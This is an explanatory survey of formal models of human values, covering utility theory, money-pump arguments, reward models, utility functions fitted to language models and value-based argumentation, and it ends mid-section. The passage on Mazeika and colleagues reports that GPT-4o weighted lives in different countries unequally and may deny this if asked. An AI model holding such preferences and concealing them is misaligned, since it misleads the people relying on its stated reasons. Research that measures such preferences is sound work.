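# Open problems in modelling human values formally

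## What a formal model of values has to represent

A formal model of human values describes what a person or group considers important, in terms precise enough for a machine to calculate with. Computer scientists build such models so that software can choose, or help people choose, in line with what those people care about. Psychologists use them to measure and compare people's values, economists to explain and assess choices, and philosophers to work out what follows from a claim like "fairness matters more than speed". These fields don't agree on what a model should contain.

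In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe video systems that let team members in separate offices see who is around. Some systems send clear pictures, which show who is present and what they are doing, and others send blurred ones. The team could also leave the cameras off. Clear pictures make the group more aware of its members but give each member less privacy.

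To pick a setting, a machine would need a list of the options, a list of the values, a score for how far each option promotes each value, and a weight for each value. Suppose the team supplies these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Privacy | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 1 | 10 |
| Blurred picture | 6 | 6 |
| Camera off | 10 | 0 |

Each option's total is its privacy score times a weight *w* between 0 and 1, plus its awareness score times 1 − *w*. The clear picture scores 10 − 9*w*, the blurred one scores 6 whatever the weight, and the camera-off option scores 10*w*. The clear picture wins when *w* is below 4/9, the blurred one wins between 4/9 and 0.6, and turning the camera off wins above 0.6. Changing the weight can therefore change the result even if nobody changes their mind about the cameras.

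A model can also rank values in a strict hierarchy, which needs no weights. Friedman and her co-authors mention a notification service, built by a researcher named Fuchs, in which one person's desire for privacy overrides colleagues' desire for awareness. Applying this hierarchy to the table above would mean turning the camera off, even if the blurred picture scored 9.9 on privacy.

Before anything could be scored on privacy, somebody had to decide what "privacy" means, and the column heading doesn't show that decision. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) uses fairness as an example. In an app through which neighbours help one another, fairness might mean that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer, which a program can check by counting. A checkable condition like this is the value's grounding, and without one "fairness" is just a label to the machine.

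### What counts as a value

In 1951 the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception of the desirable that influences people's choice of means and ends of action. Williams and Albert explain in *Values* that by "desirable" Kluckhohn meant what people think they ought to desire, which may differ from what they do desire. Kluckhohn gave the example of a man who prefers spinach to broccoli. This is only a preference if the man just likes spinach better, but it becomes one of his values if he defends it by citing the vitamins and minerals in spinach.

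The psychologist Milton Rokeach dropped the "ought" but kept the idea of a standard. In his 1973 definition, quoted in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, a value is an enduring belief that some way of acting, or some state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. He defined a value system as an organisation of such beliefs "along a continuum of relative importance".

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. By this definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. Friedman and her co-authors define a value much more broadly, as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea.

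These definitions disagree about whether a liking for morning tea is a value. It qualifies under Friedman's definition. Under Kluckhohn's it would first need a justification, and Schwartz's would presumably exclude it, along with a liking for blue ties. A model built on Friedman's wide definition can therefore include nearly any liking as a variable, while one built on Kluckhohn's requires the modeller to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

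Still, the definitions overlap a lot. Osman and d'Inverno compared ten of them and found that theorists disagree mostly about whether a value is a conception, a belief, a principle or a conviction. Theorists agree much more that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable or important, and that groups can hold them as well as individuals. Osman and d'Inverno build on the agreement and stay neutral on the rest, which seems right, since a program can use a value whether it is classed as a belief or a conviction. In the shared view, a value is something a person or group holds to be important and uses to judge options.

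### Goals, norms and preferences

A goal is a reachable state of affairs that someone wants to bring about. Kurt Lewin, one of the psychologists on Osman and d'Inverno's list, denied that values are goals in this sense. He thought that fairness, for example, guides what a person does and is not something the person tries to reach. Schwartz defines values as goals, but much of his disagreement with Lewin is about wording, because Schwartz's goals hold across situations and are never completed. A program can check whether the team has installed its video link and then stop, but it could never mark privacy as finished.

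Norms are rules of conduct for particular people in particular circumstances. Williams and Albert give the example that a teacher must not show favouritism in grading. Equality, honesty and humanitarianism all support this rule, and equality also supports other norms, such as those between husband and wife or between brothers. Because the relation between values and norms is many-to-many, a list of rules cannot substitute for a list of values. The distinction between the two is not always clear. "Be honest" sounds like a norm, but people can't follow it until they know which behaviour counts as honest.

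The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises a preference as a subjective comparison, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Unlike a preference, a value can be stated without comparing options. Different values can also lead to the same preference. Somebody on the team may prefer the blurred picture to the clear one out of concern for privacy, or because the clear one slows the connection.

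### Orders and scales

Once the values are listed, a model has to represent how they compare. The weakest useful comparison is a ranking. A ≽ B means "A is at least as important as B", and the relation must be transitive, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C then A ≽ C. The ranking is total if A ≽ B or B ≽ A holds for every pair, with a tie if both hold. For example, if the team ranks safety above privacy and privacy above awareness, the ranking is total because it compares all three pairs. It would be partial if the team put safety above the other two but had no view on how privacy compares with awareness.

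A tie is a judgement that both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold, whereas neither holds for an unranked pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several sources of such gaps in a person's ranking. The person may not have thought about the question, in which case reflection can uncover an answer they already had. The gap may admit several answers, with nothing yet determining which one the person will reach. Or the person may have no common basis for comparing the two things, as when asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Asking the person more questions will help in the first case, but probably not in the third.

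Options can be ranked in the same way as values, and numbers can represent the ranking. Suppose a team member likes the blurred picture best, having the camera off next and the clear picture least. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters on an ordinal scale.

A cardinal scale gives more information than an ordinal one. On an interval scale, which is one kind of cardinal scale, the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers are meaningful. If the blurred picture gets 10, the camera off 6 and the clear picture 0, then the step from clear to off is one and a half times the step from off to blurred. Doubling every number and adding 50 gives 70, 62 and 50, which preserves that proportion and so represents the same information. Replacing 10, 6 and 0 with 100, 2 and 1 changes the proportion and loses that information. Temperature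 in degrees Celsius is measured on an interval scale. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, which is why 12 metres is twice 6 metres.

Whether scores are ordinal or cardinal determines whether a model can add them. If we keep only the ranks from the first table, with 3 for best and 1 for worst, the camera off gets 3 on privacy, the blur 2 and the clear picture 1, and the order is reversed on awareness. With equal weights, every option totals 4. If we then relabel the awareness ranks 3, 2 and 1 as 10, 2 and 1, the order stays the same, but the clear picture's total rises to 11 while the others stay at 4. The clear picture now wins only because we changed the labels. A modeller who has collected only rankings can't justify a weighted sum, because it needs cardinal scores.

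People's answers depend on the format too. Schwartz's survey asks respondents to rate 56 values one at a time, from 7 for "of supreme importance" down to −1 for values they oppose, instead of ranking them. One of Schwartz's reasons is that ranking forces people to separate values they hold equally important, or to compare values they may feel unable to compare, such as health and social order. The ratings may not be cardinal, even though they look it, because labelling 3 "important", 6 "very important" and 7 "of supreme importance" doesn't guarantee that each point on the scale represents an equal difference in importance.

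### How existing programs represent values

The best overview of computer scientists' work on this is *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* (Morgan and Wyner, 2025). It covers value-based reasoning, in which a program justifies an action by the values at stake. Morgan and Wyner searched three databases for papers that combined terms from artificial intelligence with "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation", and added papers from two specialist workshops. They considered only open-access computer science papers in English from 2000 onwards, judged relevance from titles and abstracts, and kept 57 of 399 candidates. Sixteen of the 57 came from one workshop, Value Engineering in AI. Morgan and Wyner presented the review at a later edition of that workshop, so it is a close look at one research community.

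Many of the 57 papers never define "value", leaving a placeholder for someone else to fill. Those that do usually define values as abstract principles that guide behaviour. Some papers borrow Schwartz's ten types of value, but many of these use only a few, even though Schwartz arranges all ten in a circle where each type's position depends on its conflicts with the others.

Morgan and Wyner sort the papers by how the program incorporates the value. Going by the references they list, four papers leave it implicit. One describes a system for allocating school places that aims at educational equality. The word "equality" does not appear in its logic, which uses only facts such as whether a pupil has passed a grade threshold or has a disability. The program achieves equality if the designers chose the facts well, but it cannot detect when it fails to.

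The most common approach by far, used in 36 papers, represents each value as a labelled object in a set, such as {privacy, awareness, …}. Typically, a separate function records whether moving from one state of the world to another promotes each value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. Twelve papers use functions that take a state or an action and return a number for how well it does on a value, like a column of the camera table. Four represent values numerically, and three papers fall under two headings. Papers that label values often rank them too. Morgan and Wyner cite six papers with partial orders and three with total ones, so designers have not taken a complete ranking for granted.

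The most frequent complaint in the review is that the models require too much computation. A program that weighs consequences has to compare many possible changes of state on many values, and may not finish in time to act. When arguments are ranked, even deciding whether some audience could accept a given argument can be intractable. Morgan and Wyner are lenient about this, which is reasonable because some authors only wanted to study the logic and never meant to use it to control a robot.

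Generalisability is another open problem. Some frameworks fit one application, and others are abstract and illustrated with a toy example. Researchers have few realistic dilemmas and little data for comparing rival methods, so most claims that a framework is flexible go untested.

How values relate to goals is unclear, and the difficulty is more conceptual than technical. Some programs represent a goal and plan towards it. Others take whichever available action best promotes their values, which may or may not lead to a good outcome. Morgan and Wyner illustrate the connection with a farmer who must get seeds, a chicken and a dog across a river. In the usual form of that puzzle, the farmer has to ferry the chicken back at one point, which looks like lost progress. A program that scores one step at a time may therefore avoid that step, while a program with an explicit goal can include it in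 a plan to get everything across.

Preferences are also difficult to model. If someone prefers apples to oranges because of the taste, a model that records "having apples" as the value has recorded the wrong one. It is also unclear whether preferences among values should stay fixed or change with the situation, and when a social norm should override them.

This list mostly covers the difficulties of writing values in logic, because Morgan and Wyner chose to cover only top-down methods, in which designers write the desired behaviour into a formal system, and not methods that learn it from data. They also excluded work on argument and preference that never mentions values explicitly. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) emphasise other problems: finding out which values people hold, combining them across a group, getting from an abstract value to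 concrete behaviour, and keeping up as values change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), which draws on 172 papers, devotes whole themes to human and machine cognition and to teamwork between people and software agents, neither of which has a heading among Morgan and Wyner's difficulties.

There are four main ways to model values formally. Economists and decision theorists represent all of a person's values with one utility function, which gives each option a single number. Researchers on argumentation treat values as reasons, which different audiences rank differently. Schwartz and other psychologists treat values as part of a structure of motives that can be measured. Osman and d'Inverno define value concepts anew for each context. These researchers disagree about whether conflicting values share a scale, whether ranking values is enough to determine a choice,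 whether a value word keeps its meaning across contexts, whether what people say or what they do shows what they value, and how the values of several people combine.

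## Values as a single utility function

Anyone who adds up scores for privacy and awareness should first be able to show what the scores measure. Economists and decision theorists have a good way to do this, which starts from preferences between options instead of from values. If a person's preferences are consistent in four specified ways, a single utility function reproduces all of them. The person doesn't need to think in numbers, and doesn't need to be selfish, since a preference can come from concern for strangers as well as from a wish for comfort. The approach also covers risky choices, which a ranking of outcomes alone does not.

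### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The team member in the earlier example ranks the blurred picture first, keeping the camera off second, and the clear picture last. The blurring software sometimes fails and shows colleagues the clear picture, so switching the camera on is a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. The member would switch it on if the blur almost always worked and keep it off if the blur almost never worked. Suppose the two choices seem equally good when the blur works 60% of the time. Keeping the camera off then lies 60% of the way up from the clear picture to the blurred one, so if those two get 0 and 10, it gets 6.

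In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this method gives consistent results. The lottery *p*A + (1 − *p*)B yields A with probability *p* and B otherwise. A ≽ B now means that the person likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means that the person likes them equally. Their theorem needs four axioms, in which A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries.

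| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The person can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Comparisons carry over from one pair to the next. |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ~ B for some *p* from 0 to 1 | Some mix of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in between. |
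| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for any C and any *p* above 0 and up to 1 | Mixing the same third option into both sides, with the same chance, doesn't change the preference. |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function *u* such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To get a lottery's expected utility, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results:

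EU(L) = *p*₁*u*(O₁) + *p*₂*u*(O₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(Oₙ)

The proof works much like the camera example. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, and we give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, each outcome in between is as good as some lottery between those two. Its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery, which is 0.6 for staying off. Independence then lets us replace an outcome inside a larger lottery with its equivalent lottery. For example, a fifty-fifty chance of staying off or showing the clear picture becomes a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of the blurred picture and a 0.7 chance of the clear one. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

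The utility function *u* is unique up to a positive linear transformation, meaning that any other function that satisfies the theorem equals *au* + *b*, with *a* > 0. The theorem therefore gives an interval scale with no fixed zero or unit, so it provides no way to compare one person's utility of 6 with another's.

Continuity rules out a strict hierarchy in which privacy overrides any amount of awareness. Let A offer full privacy and full awareness, B full privacy and no awareness, and C slightly less privacy and full awareness. Under the hierarchy, A beats B and B beats C. But a lottery between A and C with even a tiny chance of C puts privacy at risk and so loses to B, while A for certain beats B. No mix of A and C is therefore exactly as good as B, though continuity requires one. People who think some things should never be risked for a small gain will therefore reject the axiom. The Stanford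 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

Independence has a better-known problem. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described choices like these, in which a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
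|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 is a sure thing, but prefer L3 to L4. The last column is the same for L1 and L2, and the same for L3 and L4, so by the independence axiom it shouldn't affect either preference. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4, so no utility function over the prizes fits both preferences. One defence is that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 brings regret, which makes it a different outcome from winning nothing in L3. This makes the preferences consistent, but redescribing outcomes without limit could make any preferences consistent. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead weakens a close relative of the axiom and adds a function for the person's attitude to risk.

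### The money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that people whose preferences run in a circle can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. Suppose a drinker can't taste a difference of one lump, and so prefers the cup with less sugar when comparing one lump with two, or two with three. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. A trader can exploit this circle:

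1. The drinker holds the one-lump cup. The trader offers the three-lump cup in exchange, and the drinker accepts.
2. The trader offers the two-lump cup for the three-lump cup, and the drinker accepts.
3. The trader offers the one-lump cup for the two-lump cup plus a penny. The drinker prefers one lump to two by enough to pay a penny, and accepts.

The drinker now has the original cup and a penny less, and the trader can start again.

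But a drinker who knows the whole plan in advance can avoid losing money. They expect to accept the third offer, so if they accept the second, they will end up with one lump and be a penny poorer. They prefer three lumps to that, so they stop after the first trade, having paid nothing.

Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the offers. The trader first asks for a penny to go away. If the drinker refuses, the trader offers to swap the drinker's one-lump cup for a cup with two lumps, and if the drinker refuses again, for a cup with three. The drinker reasons backwards. At the last offer the drinker would take three lumps, so the middle offer is a choice between two lumps and three, and the drinker would take two. The opening offer is then a choice between two lumps and one lump minus a penny, so the drinker pays the penny, even though refusing all three offers would have left the drinker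 with the same cup for free.

This version still needs two assumptions. At each offer, the drinker must consider only what is still possible, and not past plans or refusals. It must also be irrational to have preferences that would cause a pointless loss in some possible situation, even if that situation never arises. Both assumptions seem reasonable when the preferences run in a circle. But preferences can violate transitivity without forming a circle of strict preferences, and Gustafsson needs a further argument for those cases. For example, a drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet prefers three to one.

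### Putting several values into one function

So far the utility function contains options and numbers but no values. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in a popular 1976 textbook on decision analysis, build the number from parts:

U(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Here *u*ᵢ(*x*) measures how well option *x* does on value *i*, from 0 (worst level) to 1 (best level). The weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, and their meaning depends on how far apart the worst and best levels are. The camera table used this formula with two values and a scale up to 10 instead of 1.

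When options are risky, adding up a separate utility for each value is correct only under additive independence. This condition requires that the person's preferences depend only on the probability of each level of each value, not on which levels occur together. The lecture notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* illustrate it with pairs of fifty-fifty lotteries that differ only in how they combine the levels.

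Suppose a parent values the happiness of two children, Ana and Ben. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether both children go to the fair or neither does. In the other, it decides which child goes. Many parents would prefer the first lottery because they don't want to treat their children unequally. The additive formula can't represent that preference with any choice of weights, because each child has a 50% chance of going in either lottery, so both lotteries score 0.5.

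Someone modelling the parent's values could add equal treatment as a third value, which only the both-or-neither lottery is certain to promote, or could change the formula. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, derived more general formulas that include the additive one as a special case. For two values, one such formula is U = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *ku*₁*u*₂, where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *k* add up to 1. If both weights are 0.4 and *k* is 0.2, the both-or-neither lottery scores 0.5 and the other scores 0.4, which matches the parent's preference.

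For choices without risk, an additive function requires a different condition, mutual preferential independence, which means that trade-offs among any of the values don't depend on the levels of the rest. This condition justifies using the function only to rank options, so the sizes of the differences between totals have no meaning. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points to published applications that cite this condition but never mention the further assumptions about strength of preference.

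The additive form remains popular because it is easy to fit and often good enough. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) fits a linear utility function to each participant's choices about heart transplants and tests it on ten more randomly chosen questions. The function was very accurate when the utilities it assigned to two options were far apart. When they differed by 0.1 or less, one variant of the method passed the prediction to a language model that had also been given the participant's explanations. Close calls are hard for any model of human choice, so this difficulty is not evidence against the additive form.

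### Reward models

Engineers rely on the same view when they train chatbots on human judgements. People see two answers to a request and pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model then learns to give each answer a number, *r*, so that preferred answers get higher numbers. The Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians, connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

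Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a person will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. If the person picks A, the training penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the penalty, so a choice of A widens the gap between the scores a little, and a choice of B narrows it with a push nearly three times as strong. After many such comparisons, the engineers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

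Adding 50 to both rewards would not change the predicted probability, which depends only on the difference between them. Doubling them would raise the probability to 0.88, so this formula fixes the unit, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open. The unit comes from how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much they care. If nearly everyone picked the answer without a spelling mistake, the formula would put a wide gap between the two answers' rewards, even if few people minded the mistake much.

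The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive. If two-thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, the best fit gives all three answers the same number and predicts an even split on every pair.

Some software agents ask a language model, rather than human judges, how much their user would pay for things. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether one utility function can reproduce the answers. If a model estimates that a user would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would make the user indifferent to swapping them. Ford and colleagues conclude that the answers are too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarise them faithfully. The users' own preferences may be more consistent than the models' guesses about them.

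### Utility functions fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a utility function fits the choices that language models make on their own account. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and concentrated on pairs where the preference was still unclear. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

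P(*x* beats *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

The standard normal distribution function, Φ, converts a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability, so a gap of one gives about 0.84. The Bradley–Terry formula also converts a gap into a probability, but this approach allows a model's preferences to be more erratic for some outcomes than for others.

Utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, the chance that three sampled preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages and several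 ways of wording the question.

The researchers also calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to a model's utilities for different numbers of lives, then found which numbers had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, though it may deny this preference if asked directly.

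These are impressive results for the single-function view, but the design can't show that the models' preferences are complete, because the models had to pick one of the two outcomes and couldn't answer "neither". When models had no clear preference, they sometimes gave the same letter regardless of which outcome came first. Averaging over both orders turned these answers into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the split as indifference, since doing so made the utility function fit better, but a model with no basis for comparing the outcomes could give the same answers. Slightly improving one of the outcomes would be a better test, because an indifferent model should then prefer the improved outcome, while a model that can't compare the two might still have no preference.

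In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared work done for a high-ranked outcome with work done for a low-ranked one.

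The work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. What the sponsor would fund also had some effect, as work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman therefore confirm that the models' choices fit a utility function, but find no sign that this function motivates anything else the models do.

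*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes a related criticism, that Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences rather than choices between real tasks. It also cites work that found only moderate coherence in models' actual choices. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it applies to whichever set of preferences the modeller uses.

### Gaps in the ranking and missing reasons

Critics object that the theorem assumes a complete ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If preferences are just choices, completeness is automatic, since a person who has to choose will choose something. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and a person may lack one, perhaps because the options are incommensurable.

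Gustafsson replies that completeness doesn't require people to have every comparison already in mind. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums, and a person may likewise have a way to reach a ranking when needed. Gustafsson also gives a money-pump argument. Suppose someone can't compare an apple with an orange, and adding or removing a penny doesn't change that. This person may swap the apple for the orange, and then the orange for the apple minus a penny. The person doesn't have to make both swaps, so Gustafsson adds a rule of caution and a longer series of offers, in which the person has to pay.

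*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such conclusions aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may well be false. The assumption that only the remaining options matter looks vulnerable, since someone who remembers giving up the apple could refuse to take it back at a loss. Gustafsson answers that the apple is by then a sunk cost. This answer is more convincing against the coffee drinker, who could refuse only by acting against a preference. The person with the apple and the orange has no such preference, so the case for completeness is weaker than the case against circular preferences.

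Many decision theorists therefore relax completeness but keep the other axioms. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, they require only that a person *could* fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking those axioms. A model can then hold several utility functions, one for each way of filling the gaps. Suppose the team in the camera example agrees only that the weight of privacy lies between 0.4 and 0.5. The clear picture then scores between 5.5 and 6.4, the blurred picture scores 6, and turning the camera off scores between 4 and 5. Turning the camera off is eliminated because the blurred picture beats it at every permitted weight. The clear and blurred pictures each win at some weights, so the machine needs a further rule to choose between them. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the highest worst score, which here is the blurred picture.

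Critics also complain that a utility function doesn't show why anyone prefers anything. Defenders can answer that it was only meant to represent preferences, and that the description of an outcome can include whatever matters to the person, such as whether it involves a lie. The additive model partly explains preferences, because it shows which values raised an option's score. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List go further and make preferences depend on the properties that a person sees in each option in a given context. Their model does give reasons for preferences, but only by adding what critics said a utility function lacks.

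The reasons behind people's utilities matter most when circumstances change. Two team members may give the three camera settings the same utilities, one for privacy and the other because of a slow connection. Once the office installs a faster connection, the one with the slow connection will probably switch to the clear picture, and the one who wanted privacy will not. A machine that stored only their utilities could not predict which one would switch.

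## Values as reasons ranked by an audience

Value-based argumentation models people's reasons. The modeller writes down the arguments for and against an option and attaches a value to each argument. A ranking of the values then determines which arguments succeed. Trevor Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) introduced the method with a dispute about income tax. One person wants to raise the tax to promote equality, and another opposes this because enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept the other's argument. The first, for example, may agree that rewarding enterprise is right, but not at the expense of equality. They disagree because they rank the two values differently, not because either has made a mistake in logic.

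Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, trace the idea to two philosophers. Chaïm Perelman, who worked on legal reasoning, held that the acceptability of an argument depends on its audience. A judge often hears sound arguments from both sides and must choose by asking which values the law ought to protect. John Searle explained why such disagreement can be rational. Factual questions have right answers because beliefs have to fit the one world that exists. But when people act, they try to make the world fit their desires, and reasonable people can want different futures.

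### Attack and defeat

Bench-Capon built on a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's argumentation framework is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" records which argument attacks which. The framework does not represent the content of the arguments. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and if, whenever an argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. It represents a complete position that someone could consistently hold.

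The two tax arguments attack each other, so each alone is a preferred extension. Dung's framework therefore shows that both positions are defensible but gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework has five parts, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, valpref⟩. V is a non-empty set of values, and val assigns each argument the one value that accepting it would promote or protect. An audience is anyone who ranks the values in a particular way, and valpref is the audience's preference relation over the values, which must be transitive and asymmetric.

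Argument A defeats argument B if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's. An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments have the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. For an audience that puts equality first, the argument for raising the tax defeats the argument against it, and the attack in the other direction fails.

Given a total ranking, working out what an audience should accept is simple:

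1. Delete every attack that fails.
2. Accept every argument that has no remaining attacker.
3. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks, remove it, and return to step 2.

This procedure gives exactly one answer unless some arguments with the same value attack each other in a circle. Any other circle contains an attack on an argument with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails, which breaks the circle. Bench-Capon regards a circle within a single value as a sign of faulty reasoning.

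### Hal and Carla

Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He rushes to the house of Carla, another diabetic, finds her out, and uses some of her insulin to save his life. The legal scholars Coleman and Christie disagreed about whether Hal must compensate her. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), builds up their dispute one argument at a time. These are the main ones:

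| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may use other people's property to save his life. | Life | – |
| B: It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights. | Property | A |
| C: If Hal compensates Carla, he does not infringe her rights. | Property | B, E |
| D: Nobody should die because they are poor, so Hal need not pay. | Life | C |
| E: Hal is endangering Carla's life. | Life | A |
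| F: Carla has plenty of insulin. | Fact | E |

Coleman's position requires only arguments A, B and C. B and C have the same value, so C defeats B under either ranking and A is accepted. Hal may therefore take the insulin, but he has to pay for it.

Christie adds D. If life ranks above property, D defeats C. B is then undefeated, but its attack on A fails because A's value ranks higher. If property ranks above life, D's attack on C fails and C defeats B. Both audiences accept A, so A is *objectively acceptable*, meaning acceptable under every ranking. C is only *subjectively acceptable*, meaning acceptable under some rankings. Without values, D would defeat C, leaving B to defeat A, so Hal would not be justified.

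Argument E attacks A and has the same value, so it defeats A unless something defeats E first. Only C attacks E, and C succeeds only if property ranks above life. An audience that ranks property first can therefore accept A, the argument that Hal may save his own life, but an audience that ranks life first must reject it.

Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience has to rank first, since rejecting a fact because of one's values is wishful thinking. Argument F rests on fact, so it defeats E under both rankings and thereby defends A.

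| Arguments considered | Accepted if life ranks first | Accepted if property ranks first | Accepted under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| A to D | A, B, D | A, C, D | A, D |
| A to E | B, D, E | A, C, D | D |
| A to F | A, B, D, F | A, C, D, F | A, D, F |

"Objectively acceptable" means only that an argument is accepted under every ranking of the values, given these arguments and these attacks. Bench-Capon's 2002 analysis of the same case uses a slightly different list of arguments, and there the argument that Hal may do anything to save his life fails under both rankings. In that version the demand for compensation attacks A, whereas in the 2003 version paying compensation protects A. Both ways of modelling the case are reasonable, and the choice between them affects the outcome for Hal more than the ranking does. Bench-Capon assumes that the people in a dispute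 already agree on which arguments there are and which attack which, but often they won't.

Researchers also disagree about what should happen to a failed attack. In the table, an audience that puts life first accepts both A and B, although B attacks A. *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) describes other frameworks that reverse such an attack, so that A would defeat B. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that reversal treats a consideration as refuted when people acknowledge it but do not act on it. They seem right about this case, since a person who puts life first can still think Hal owes Carla something.

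Real courts face similar choices. In the New York case of Pierson v Post (1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. One argument was that pursuit alone does not make a hunter the owner, a rule that keeps the law clear. Another was that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, a rule that encourages useful vermin hunting. These arguments attack each other. The court preferred clarity and decided for Pierson. A court that ranked the two values the other way could have decided for Post without finding any flaw in Pierson's case.

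### From arguments to actions

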